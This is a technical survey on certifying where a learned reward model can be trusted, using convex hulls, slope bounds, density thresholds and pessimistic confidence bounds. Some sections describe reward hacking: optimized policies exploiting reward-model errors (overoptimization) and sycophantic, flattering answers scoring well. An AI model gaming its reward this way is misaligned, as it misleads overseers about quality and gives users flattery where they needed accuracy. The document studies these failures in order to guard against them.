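# Certifying where a learned reward is trustworthy from the support of its rated data

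## Reward models, rated data and the meaning of support

A reward model is a neural network that scores behavior, either a response to a prompt or an action in a state. Developers use one when nobody can write a formula for the quality they want, such as the helpfulness of a reply or the faithfulness of a summary. Human raters judge a limited number of examples, the network learns to reproduce their judgments, and it then scores behavior that nobody has rated. The surveys cited in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) list policy optimization, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation among the uses of reward models.

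The rated data are the prompts and responses, or states and actions, that people rated. Ideally, a checked region surrounds them, meaning a set of behavior for which the ratings and some stated assumptions justify a limit on the reward model's error. Without any assumptions, the region would contain only the rated examples. Researchers draw its boundary with convex hulls (all weighted averages of the data points), with estimates of how densely the ratings fall, or with conformal methods, which use held-out data to set a threshold that bounds an error rate without a model of the data distribution. A boundary with a justified limit on error is a certificate, and it is useful in practice only if whatever optimizes the score stays inside it.

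### From comparisons to a score

Raters of language models seldom give absolute marks. They see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. The usual bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. In the derivation given by the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats response $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

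$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. To fit the score, developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number $r_\theta$, and adjust the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

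over all comparisons, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair with equal scores costs $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the cost falls toward zero as the chosen response pulls ahead.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and training has given them strengths of 1, 4 and 42. Their scores are the natural logarithms of these strengths: 0, 1.39 and 3.74. The model predicts that raters will choose B over A 80 percent of the time, and C over A about 98 percent of the time.

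*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons alone can therefore support a bound on the error in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, but not on the error in an absolute score, unless somebody fixes a zero by convention.

### What optimization does to the distribution

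A policy is the distribution over responses or actions that an optimizer changes. The reference policy is the fixed one used for comparison, often the language model before reinforcement learning. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the returned response. If no two responses tie, the chance of returning $y$ is $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With N = 16, best-of-N selection returns response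 C $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81$ percent of the time, though the reference policy produces it only 10 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The common objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the reference policy (the KL divergence, defined below). Its exact solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

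At $\beta = 1$, this multiplies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by the strengths 1, 4 and 42 to get 0.6, 1.2 and 4.2. Dividing each by their sum gives optimized probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Nobody can enumerate all possible texts, so practical algorithms approach this solution by sampling responses and taking gradient steps.

Neither procedure accounts for how many ratings a score is based on. If the raters saw samples from the reference policy, C made up a tenth of what they read, and it now makes up seven tenths of the output. If the strength of 42 was a mistake and the true figure was 2, correct scores would have left C at exactly 10 percent. Such errors do not average out, because the optimizer favors responses that the reward model overrates and drops those it underrates. The danger grows with stronger optimization. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains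 that a larger N brings in more candidates from the tail of the reference distribution, where the reward model is more prone to error.

More ratings of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent the raters' judgments exactly. Training finds the best fit for responses from the starting model, which is generally not the best fit for responses from the optimized model, even with unlimited comparisons. A network flexible enough to match the raters everywhere would avoid this problem with unlimited ratings, but not with a finite number.

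The resulting failure is called overoptimization. The proxy reward (the score being optimized) rises while the gold reward (the standard against which people judge the result) falls. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The gold reward usually starts to fall late in optimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that for the first few epochs, training on a proxy can raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, and that the decline may begin only after long optimization. Experiments that use a model in place of the raters have traced the gold reward's full rise and fall.

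### Support, ratios and divergences

The support of a distribution is the set of behavior to which it gives positive probability. The density ratio is the starting point for measuring how far a policy has moved within or beyond well-covered behavior. It is the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy or in the rated data.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimized probability | Density ratio |
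|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

The largest ratio is 7. The coverage coefficient is the average ratio under the new policy:

$$C = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = 0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.7 \cdot 7 \approx 5.05.$$

The chi-squared divergence is $C - 1$, here about 4.05. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front, so in their convention it is about 2.03.) The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead:

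$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.7 \ln 7 \approx 1.10 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

For any policy with coverage coefficient $C$, the average size of the reward error is at most $\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error under the reference policy. If the scores of A and B are right and that of C is off by $e$, the mean squared error under the reference policy is $0.1e^2$, so the bound for the optimized policy is $\sqrt{5.05 \times 0.1}\,e \approx 0.71e$. The actual average is $0.7e$. The bound is not always this tight, but it shows how an error that looked minor when C was rare makes the average error large once C is common.

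KL divergence increases much less than the coverage coefficient when a policy favors responses that are rare under the reference policy. If a policy puts half its probability on a response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws, that response adds about 6.6 nats to the KL divergence and 250,000 to the coverage coefficient. The two measures can also rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that always returns B has a higher KL divergence than the policy that mostly returns C, 1.20 nats compared with 1.10, but its coverage coefficient of 3.33 is lower, so by that measure it stays closer to what raters saw.

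Literal support cannot show where a language model's learned reward is trustworthy. The softmax function that turns a network's outputs into token probabilities never returns zero, so every string of tokens has positive probability and lies in the support. Ackermann and colleagues use this fact to justify reweighting old comparisons by density ratios, which is formally valid whenever the new policy's support lies inside the old policy's. But their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the weight on a comparison is the product of two ratios, one for each response. If both responses are as undersampled as C, the weight is already 49. Zhao notes that the probability of a sequence of real text can be astronomically small, so a bound of this kind may hold but be too loose to be useful.

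In practice, then, support has to mean probability above some threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 keeps A and B and excludes C. Choosing a threshold for real text is harder. If a model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability below $10^{-60}$, and so does nearly everything else the model writes. A cutoff on raw string probability would therefore exclude ordinary answers along with strange ones. One can correct for length, or estimate density over a numerical representation that places similar responses close together. The result of the second method depends on whether the representation separates responses that raters would distinguish.

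### Coverage of what?

Rated data has to cover both prompts and responses, and it can cover one without the other. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) draws prompts from one distribution and the rated responses to each prompt from another, which is unknown and need not be the reference policy. If the rated responses came from some other model, such as an older one, a policy's small KL divergence from the reference policy is no evidence that raters saw responses similar to that policy's.

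On the prompt side, *TPO* (2026) describes a benchmark in which six latent groups make up between 3 and 40 percent of the training data but appear equally often at test time. All six groups appear in training, but the smallest grows from 3 percent of the data to about 17, so the model's errors on it count more than five times as much. The benchmark also replaces at most one word per prompt with a synonym, which changes the string in a way a person would hardly notice.

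Errors can also compound over a sequence of steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats text generation as a sequence of states, each consisting of everything written so far, with the next token as the action. One unusual token puts the model in an unusual state, from which further unusual tokens are more likely. The paper cites a classic result on policies that imitate recorded behavior. If the policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the recorded states, the bound on total mistakes over $T$ steps grows as $T^2\epsilon$. It grows only as $T\epsilon$ if the training states come from the policy's own runs. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the two terms are 10 and 0.1. The theorem concerns imitation, not reward models, but a similar problem arises for any region drawn around single responses or actions,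 because each step can look familiar while the path as a whole leads outside the rated data.

### Describing, bounding and staying inside

Certifying a reward model involves three separate tasks, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. The first is to describe the region the rated data covers, using a rule that decides whether any new response falls inside it. The second is to bound the error by proving or estimating how far the model's scores can differ from the raters' judgments in that region. The third is to constrain the policy to that region during optimization, so that the bound applies to the responses it produces.

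*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports an experiment in which distance from the training data and an estimate of reward error moved in opposite directions. Distance was measured in a reward model's internal representation, from a response to the average of a sample of that model's training examples. The error estimate was disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. The policies were trained with direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model and uses a coefficient $\beta$ to hold it near the reference policy. As $\beta$ increased, distance fell (rank correlation −1.00) and disagreement rose (rank correlation +1.00). Distance to a single average describes the data only crudely, and disagreement between networks is not the same as error against raters. Still, reward models can be more uncertain about a response even when it is near the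 center of the data.

Keeping the optimizer inside the checked region is a separate problem, because the common constraints are not defined in terms of that region. A trust region limits how far a policy may move from another policy. A limit of 1.15 nats of KL divergence allows the policy that returns C 70 percent of the time and rejects the one that always returns B. A support constraint forbids behavior outside the support and leaves the policy free to reweight the rest. A support threshold of 0.2 rejects the first policy and allows the second. Pessimism chooses by a lower confidence bound on the reward, so it penalizes C only to the extent that the bound reflects how rarely raters saw C.

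### Agreement with the raters

A learned reward's score can differ from real quality because of two kinds of error. Extrapolation error is the gap between the score and what the raters would have said about behavior they never saw. Rater error is the gap between what the raters said and what they should have said. Even a perfect certificate built from ratings would limit only extrapolation error.

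Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same online textbook, stresses the second component. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, a failure to generalize to new examples of the same task, from overoptimization, in which the policy does improve on its metric but the metric was never quite right. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the problem to distribution shift. Both problems can occur in the same training run, but they call for different remedies, and a boundary around the rated data addresses only the shift. Lambert's example of a flawed metric is sycophancy. If raters favor supportive and confident answers over accurate ones, flattery scores well even in the middle of the rated data. More comparisons from the same raters would tighten the certificate without correcting this bias.

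Raters also disagree, and Zhao points out that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority. The criterion for preference can also change. The benchmark in *TPO*, which scores the emotional content of text, includes a test in which the criterion shifts from fear toward anger. A hull or density estimate fitted to the responses could not detect that shift, because the responses can stay the same.

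## What can be proved about a region drawn around the rated points

Ratings determine a reward only at the rated points. If a reward function $r$ matches the ratings and a function $h$ is zero at every rated point, then $r + h$ also matches the ratings, and it can differ from $r$ by any amount everywhere else. In an example from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the observed value is 2 at $x = 2$ and 4 at $x = 8$. Both $x/3 + 4/3$ and $|x - 4|$ fit these observations, but at $x = 5$, midway between them, the first gives 3 and the second gives 1.

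Held-out ratings do not remove the ambiguity, because they only add points where $h$ must be zero. They can bound the average error over the distribution they came from, but an optimizer changes that distribution. Agreement over a whole region does not guarantee agreement outside it either. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, considers polynomials on a box containing the convex hull of the training data. At a high enough degree, infinitely many polynomials nearly coincide inside the hull and differ outside it.

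Every certificate therefore needs an assumption that rules out most choices of $h$. It must be an assumption about the raters' judgments, because a certificate bounds the gap between the network's score and theirs, and even complete knowledge of the network would determine only the network's score.

### Linear rewards and the convex hull

Suppose the raters' score is a linear function of two known features, plus a constant. Raters give 0 to the point (0,0), 2 to (4,0) and 1 to (0,4). Only $0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2$ fits, and its value at (1,1) is 0.75. The same answer follows without solving for the coefficients, because (1,1) is a weighted average of the rated points:

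$$(1,1) = \tfrac12(0,0) + \tfrac14(4,0) + \tfrac14(0,4), \qquad \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 1 = 0.75.$$

If each rating can be off by up to 0.2, the error at (1,1) is at most 0.2, because it is the same weighted average of the three rating errors. The point (8,0) lies outside the triangle, and the only way to write it with weights that sum to one is $-1\cdot(0,0) + 2\cdot(4,0)$. If the rating at (0,0) is too low by 0.2 and the rating at (4,0) is too high by 0.2, the error at (8,0) is $0.2 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

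In general, let $\hat r$ be the learned linear score, and let $\eta$ be its largest error at any rated point. If $z = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with $\sum_i \lambda_i = 1$, then

$$|\hat r(z) - r(z)| \le \eta \sum_i |\lambda_i|.$$

The sum on the right equals one if no weight is negative, and such weights exist exactly when $z$ is in the hull. The hull is thus the region where errors at the rated points do not grow. Comparisons give only differences in score, but the same argument applies. If the learned difference between any two rated responses to a prompt is off by at most $\eta$, then the learned difference between any two responses in their hull is also off by at most $\eta$.

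A linear program can check whether a point lies in the convex hull of the rated points. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) use one in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* to search for nonnegative weights, summing to one, that make the point a weighted average of the rated points. The check runs in polynomial time, although listing the faces of the hull is NP-hard.

On its own, an error bound of 0.6 at (8,0) gives an optimizer little reason to stay away. The learned score there is 4, so the true score is at least 3.4, which is higher than any point in the triangle can reach. Farther along the axis, the guaranteed score at $(x_1, 0)$ is $0.4x_1 + 0.2$, which rises with $x_1$. If the reward were linear everywhere, leaving the hull would be the right choice. The reason to stay inside is that the certificate assumes linearity, which becomes harder to believe far from the ratings.

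Linearity can also fail inside the hull. The product $x_1x_2$ is zero at all three rated points, so a true reward of $0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 + x_1x_2$ fits the ratings exactly. At (1,1) this reward equals 1.75, so the learned score is too low by 1, although the certified error bound there was 0.2.

A single missing feature causes a similar problem. Suppose raters also care about rudeness, but all three rated responses were polite. The ratings then don't constrain the weight on rudeness at all, and the model gives a rude response at (1,1) the same 0.75 as a polite one. The rude response appears to be inside the triangle of rated points in two coordinates, but it would lie well off that flat triangle if rudeness were a third coordinate.

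If the raters' score stays within $m$ of some linear function, the bound inside the hull rises only from $\eta$ to $\eta + 2m$. With $m = 0.1$, the example's bound becomes 0.4 at (1,1) and 1.0 at (8,0). But $m$ has to be assumed, because a finite set of ratings can't rule out a large departure from linearity between the rated points.

### From single responses to whole policies

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the hull to whole policies. A policy is safe if it keeps certain costs under fixed limits. Several demonstrators behave safely while pursuing different goals, and their rewards, the cost functions and the limits are all unknown. The main assumption is that each cost is linear in known features. The paper represents a policy $\pi$ by $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, the expected total of each feature over a run, with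 later steps counting for less.

Expected cost is then linear in $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$. If every demonstrator respects a limit, so does any policy whose $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ is a weighted average of theirs, even if the costs are unknown. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and costs for which every demonstrator is optimal and safe but that policy breaks a limit. The same reasoning would bound expected reward if people rated the average performance of several policies and the reward were linear in the features.

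This construction also keeps the optimizer inside the region. Each face of the hull becomes a linear constraint, and a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can enforce these constraints. Lindner and colleagues did this in gridworlds and a driving simulator.

In practice, one has to estimate the feature totals from sampled runs. To keep violations below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the theorem asks for more than

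$$\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

runs per demonstrator, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of limits, $k$ the number of demonstrators and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With 10 features, 3 limits, 20 demonstrators, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about 35,000 runs each. A simulator can supply that many. Human drivers probably cannot.

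The guarantee covers averages, so single actions can lie far outside anything people demonstrated. A policy that produces (0,0) half the time and (8,0) the other half averages (4,0), which is in the hull of the earlier example. This does no harm if the reward is exactly linear, but if raters dislike responses with $x_1$ above 4, they will dislike half of what the policy produces even though its average is in the hull.

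When an environment has finitely many states and actions, the visit frequency of each state–action pair can serve as a feature, and any cost is linear in these features. This requires one dimension per pair, which for text means one for every possible combination of context and next token.

### Balls around rated points

A weaker assumption than linearity is that the raters' score changes gradually. Say that it has slope at most $L$ if the scores of two points at distance $D$ never differ by more than $LD$, and let $\hat L$ be the corresponding constant for the network. (The usual name is Lipschitz constant.) If the network's error at a rated point $x_i$ is at most $\eta$, then for any other point $z$

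$$|\hat r(z) - r(z)| \le \eta + (L + \hat L)\,\lVert z - x_i\rVert.$$

Suppose the learned reward is within $\eta$ of the true reward at every rated point, and the true and learned rewards have Lipschitz constants $L$ and $\hat L$. Then for any tolerated error $\tau > \eta$, the learned reward is within $\tau$ of the true reward everywhere in a ball of radius $(\tau - \eta)/(L + \hat L)$ around each rated point. For example, if $L = \hat L = 0.6$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the radius is 0.5.

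For a single response, one can compare the network's score with the range that the ratings and $L$ allow, without using $\hat L$. The table gives these ranges for the three-point example, with ratings off by up to 0.2.

| Assumption about the raters' score | Possible score at (1,1) | Possible score at (8,0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | any |
| Slope at most 0.6 | −0.10 to 1.05 | −0.60 to 4.60 |
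| Within 0.1 of a linear function | 0.35 to 1.15 | 3.00 to 5.00 |
| Exactly linear | 0.55 to 0.95 | 3.40 to 4.60 |

Usable slope constants for deep networks are hard to obtain. The safe method is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. Twenty layers that can each double distances give a bound of $2^{20}$, about a million. The actual slope may be far smaller, because the directions that one layer stretches most are seldom the ones the next layer stretches most. But with a million in the denominator of the radius, the balls are too small to contain anything except the rated points. Measuring the slope at sampled inputs may underestimate it, since the sample can miss the steepest place. In language models, the slope of standard dot-product attention grows without limit as its inputs grow, so a finite constant exists only on a bounded set of inputs.

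The raters' constant $L$ is harder to bound, because it depends on human judgment and cannot be found by analyzing the network. A finite set of ratings can raise the lower bound on $L$ but cannot give an upper bound. In the example, a gap of 2 across a distance of 4 shows that $L$ is at least 0.4, after allowing for rating errors. For text, $L$ can be very large, because adding "not" to a long reply may barely change its numerical representation and still reverse the raters' verdict. Distance also depends on the representation. Yousefzadeh notes that two images can be close together as pixels and far apart in the features a network has learned, or the reverse.

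### Where all consistent functions agree

The hull and the balls come from the same construction. It starts with a class of functions that might include the raters' score and discards those that do not fit the ratings. If the remaining functions all give similar values at a new point, the score there is certified, whichever of them is the true one.

Li and colleagues built a theory on this idea, which they call "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the algorithm must either predict the value to within $\epsilon$ or output "I don't know" and receive the answer. Its predictions must almost never be wrong, and the number of times it outputs "I don't know" must stay below a fixed bound. In their main example, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three known numbers, with unknown weights. After observing a cost of 3 for [1,1,1] and 1 for [1,0,0], the algorithm can subtract to get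 a cost of 2 for [0,1,1]. These observations don't constrain the cost of [0,0,1], so for that input it outputs "I don't know". An ordinary regression could settle on weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations, and predict a cost of 1 when the true cost is 0.

This guarantee suits reward models unusually well because it holds even if an adversary picks the inputs, so it also holds if an optimizer does. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* considers a similar scheme for predicting human answers, in which the system uses its predictions where it estimates they will be reliable and gathers training data elsewhere.

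The guarantee can require many questions. With exact observations, $d$ answers are enough to learn a linear function with $d$ features. With noisy observations, the bound that Li and colleagues cite grows roughly as $d^3/\epsilon^4$, which for 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$ is about $10^{10}$ requests to the raters, before constants and logarithms. If the true function is outside the assumed class, the predictions have no guarantee. A learner can hedge by keeping several classes and predicting only where all of them agree. In the example with observations at 2 and 8, a learner that allowed for both lines and distances would have to ask about $x = 5$.

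Selective classification lets a classifier abstain in the same way, but it assumes that inputs come from one fixed distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyze the trade-off between how often a classifier answers and how often it errs. They show that if the labels contain no noise and the true function is in the class, a classifier can be trained to never err when it answers. For noisy labels, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, prove that a classifier can match the best function in the class on the inputs it accepts, and that under certain conditions the share it rejects shrinks as the data grow. The best function in the class may still be poor, and their procedure requires a computationally infeasible minimization, which they approximate. In the noise-free case, agreement among the functions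 that fit the data guarantees a correct answer at any accepted point, even one from a different distribution. This guarantee doesn't cover the share of points accepted, so the classifier could abstain on nearly every response from an optimized policy.

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) give the algorithm labeled examples from the training distribution and unlabeled examples from a second one. For a reward model, the second set would be responses sampled from the optimized policy. The algorithm either rejects, or accepts and outputs a predictor that, with high probability, has low error on the second distribution. It must also accept with high probability when the two distributions are identical, which rules out an algorithm that always rejects.

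One method works for classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary through the origin. It locates the boundary to within a small margin, then counts the new points that fall where the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, this method alone needs exponentially many samples in the dimension. Klivans and colleagues avoid this by also checking that low-degree polynomials have similar averages on the rated points and the new points.

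The guarantee has two large limitations for reward models. First, it requires the algorithm to accept when the two distributions are identical, but not otherwise, so the algorithm may reject every policy that optimization has changed. Second, no algorithm can guarantee an error much below $\lambda$, the smallest total error that any one function in the class achieves on both distributions, and nobody can estimate $\lambda$ from unlabeled responses. If no single function in the class fits the raters' judgments of both the old and the new responses, the algorithm can accept a predictor that is badly wrong.

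Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the guarantee to numerical scores and to networks with bounded slope. They assume nothing about where the new inputs fall, but the running time climbs steeply with depth. For inputs in a ball of radius one, it includes 2 raised to a power of roughly $k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon$, where $t$ is the number of layers and $k$ the number of neurons in the first. With ten layers, a single neuron in the first and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is about 5,000. The algorithm also fits its own predictor, essentially a polynomial regression, and the certificate applies to that predictor, not to a reward network the developer has already trained.

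The framework closest to a checked region is PQ learning, which Klivans and colleagues discuss as related to their own. The algorithm must output both a predictor and a region. The predictor must have low error on new points inside the region, and the region must contain nearly all of the training distribution. The earliest methods depended on subroutines that researchers believe take more than polynomial time even for simple classes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite later work that gives efficient algorithms for some classes, but only for yes-or-no labels, not numerical scores.

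### The hull in high dimension

A hull certificate helps only with points inside the hull, and in high dimension hardly any new points are. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. If there are fewer than $2^{d/2}/d$ data points, the probability that a new point falls in their hull tends to zero as $d$ grows. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is

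$$\frac{2^{50}}{100} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{13},$$

or about eleven trillion rated examples.

They also state the converse, that a new point almost surely falls inside the region once the data exceed the threshold, but this cannot be right for a ball. In 100 dimensions, about half of all new points lie more than 0.993 of the way from the center to the surface. To enclose such a point, the data must include a point in the thin cap beyond it, and a random data point lands there with probability below $10^{-90}$, so eleven trillion examples would be far too few.

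Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 features that a trained image network computes. With 10 features, 90 to 95 percent of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the data set, but with 30 features, at most 14 percent did. How hard the data are to cover depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing them, so a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions is as hard to cover as a cloud that fills them. Barbiero and colleagues add that if there are more dimensions than data points, the hull has no volume, and a new point almost never belongs to it. The internal representations of large language models have thousands of dimensions.

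One reply is to compute the hull from only a few features, so that more new points fall inside it. The reward then has to be linear in those features, however, and any feature left out may matter as rudeness did in the earlier example. Adding features makes linearity more plausible but leaves fewer new points inside the hull. This trade-off is probably the most serious obstacle to a hull certificate for a learned reward, and more ratings of the usual kind ease it only slowly.

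Another reply is to enlarge the hull. The linear bound lets us accept any point with $\sum_i|\lambda_i| \le 2$ if we tolerate twice the error. In the three-point example, this extends the region along the first axis from (4,0) to (6,0). Points just outside the hull then get a weaker bound instead of none, but only if linearity holds there too. Confidence ellipsoids, from the theory of pessimism, make a similar allowance for random errors.

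Balestriero and colleagues reject the hull as a measure of generalization. Image classifiers are accurate on test images that nearly all lie outside it, so a prediction outside the hull is not necessarily bad. Barbiero and colleagues defend the hull because they found it useful for separating interpolation from extrapolation on 109 classification data sets. They concede that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull, near known examples, than on one in an empty region inside it. The accuracy of image classifiers is weak evidence that a learned reward can be trusted outside the hull, because their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, whereas an optimizer selects responses for their high scores.

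### Which shape fits the support?

The convex hull of a sample can miss nearly all of the distribution's probability, even in two dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe a disc with almost all of its probability on the rim. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so it misses the rest of the rim however large the sample is.

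Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding, after seeing only familiar data, whether a new point comes from somewhere else. A detector describes a region but doesn't bound any reward error. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method works in general if the supports of familiar and unfamiliar data are only assumed to be disjoint, and that each shape of region needs its own further assumption. Balls work if the two supports are at least a known distance apart. A density threshold works if the density of the familiar data varies smoothly, with known constants. The hull works if the familiar support is convex and the distribution has a density, although no fixed sample size is enough for all such distributions.

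Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that detection is also impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Strictly speaking, language models always produce overlap, because they give every string a positive probability. For data that do not overlap, Fang and colleagues find that detectors built from fully connected networks can learn the task if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of 200-token texts is finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it contains more than $10^{939}$ texts, so the theorem gives no practical assurance.

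### Density depends on the coordinates

A density threshold looks like a natural way to exclude rarely rated behavior, but the region it draws depends on how one measures the behavior. Suppose a feature $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$ in the rated data. A threshold of 0.5 excludes every point below $x = 0.25$. Now record $u = x^2$ instead. For any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(u \le t) = P(x \le \sqrt t) = \int_0^{\sqrt t} 2x\,dx = t,$$

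so $u$ is uniform, with density 1 everywhere. Any threshold now keeps all of the points or none of them. With $v = x^4$, the density is $1/(2x^2)$, which is highest near zero. The points that the first threshold excluded have become the densest, and neither the data nor the raters have changed.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this can happen with nearly any distribution. For any positive density on a convex set and any continuous target score that stays above some positive number, some continuous, reversible change of coordinates makes the density equal to the target. Better estimation does not help, since the result assumes that the density is known exactly. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Garov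 and Chaudhuri's positive result for density thresholds is consistent with this, because it assumes smoothness with known constants in one set of coordinates.

Density is still informative when combined with the local slope of the reward. In one dimension, the expected number of ratings close enough to certify a point is proportional to the density divided by that slope. Stretching the axis divides both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Using a density threshold alone amounts to assuming that the slope is the same everywhere in the developer's chosen coordinates.

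Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. They add that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data such as text, where probabilities belong to whole strings, although choices such as how to split text into tokens can have similar effects. The problem returns if a developer embeds the text as vectors and estimates density there. A ratio of string probabilities needs no embedding, but computing it requires knowing how likely each response was under the process that produced the rated data. That is simple if a single saved model wrote the responses, and much harder if they came from people or a mixture of older models.

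## What can be proved about pessimism when ratings cover only some behavior

Pessimism lowers each response's score to the reward that the ratings and the stated assumptions guarantee, whereas a region drawn around the rated points sorts behavior into inside and outside. Under pessimism, a response that raters seldom saw can still be chosen, but only if its score is the highest after a large deduction.

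### From a confidence set to a choice

The procedure first uses the ratings to build a confidence set, which is a set of reward functions that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. A policy's worst-case value is the lowest expected reward that any function in the set gives it, and the developer picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. For a single response, the worst case is a lower confidence bound, meaning the score minus its margin of error.

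In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had learned scores of 0, 1.39 and 3.74, with A's score fixed at zero by convention. Suppose the ratings determine B's score to within 0.2, but C's only to within 3.2, because raters seldom saw C. The lower bounds are then 0, 1.19 and 0.54, so the pessimistic choice is B, whereas a developer who trusted the learned scores would choose C. If C's true strength is 2, its true score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and B is the better response.

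The standard guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ its worst-case value, and $\hat\pi$ the policy chosen. If the set contains the true reward, then for any comparator $\pi$

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) - \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi).$$

The first step holds because a worst case never exceeds the true value, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst case. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the comparator alone. Against B, for instance, the loss is at most $1.59 - 1.19 = 0.4$, however little anyone knows about C. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past actions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and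 colleagues, 2021) are the usual references.

Theorists call this condition single-policy coverage, because the data need to cover only one good policy. Maximizing the learned score directly has no guarantee under this condition, because its loss also includes the reward error at whatever policy the optimizer chooses. A guarantee would require data that cover every policy the optimizer might reach.

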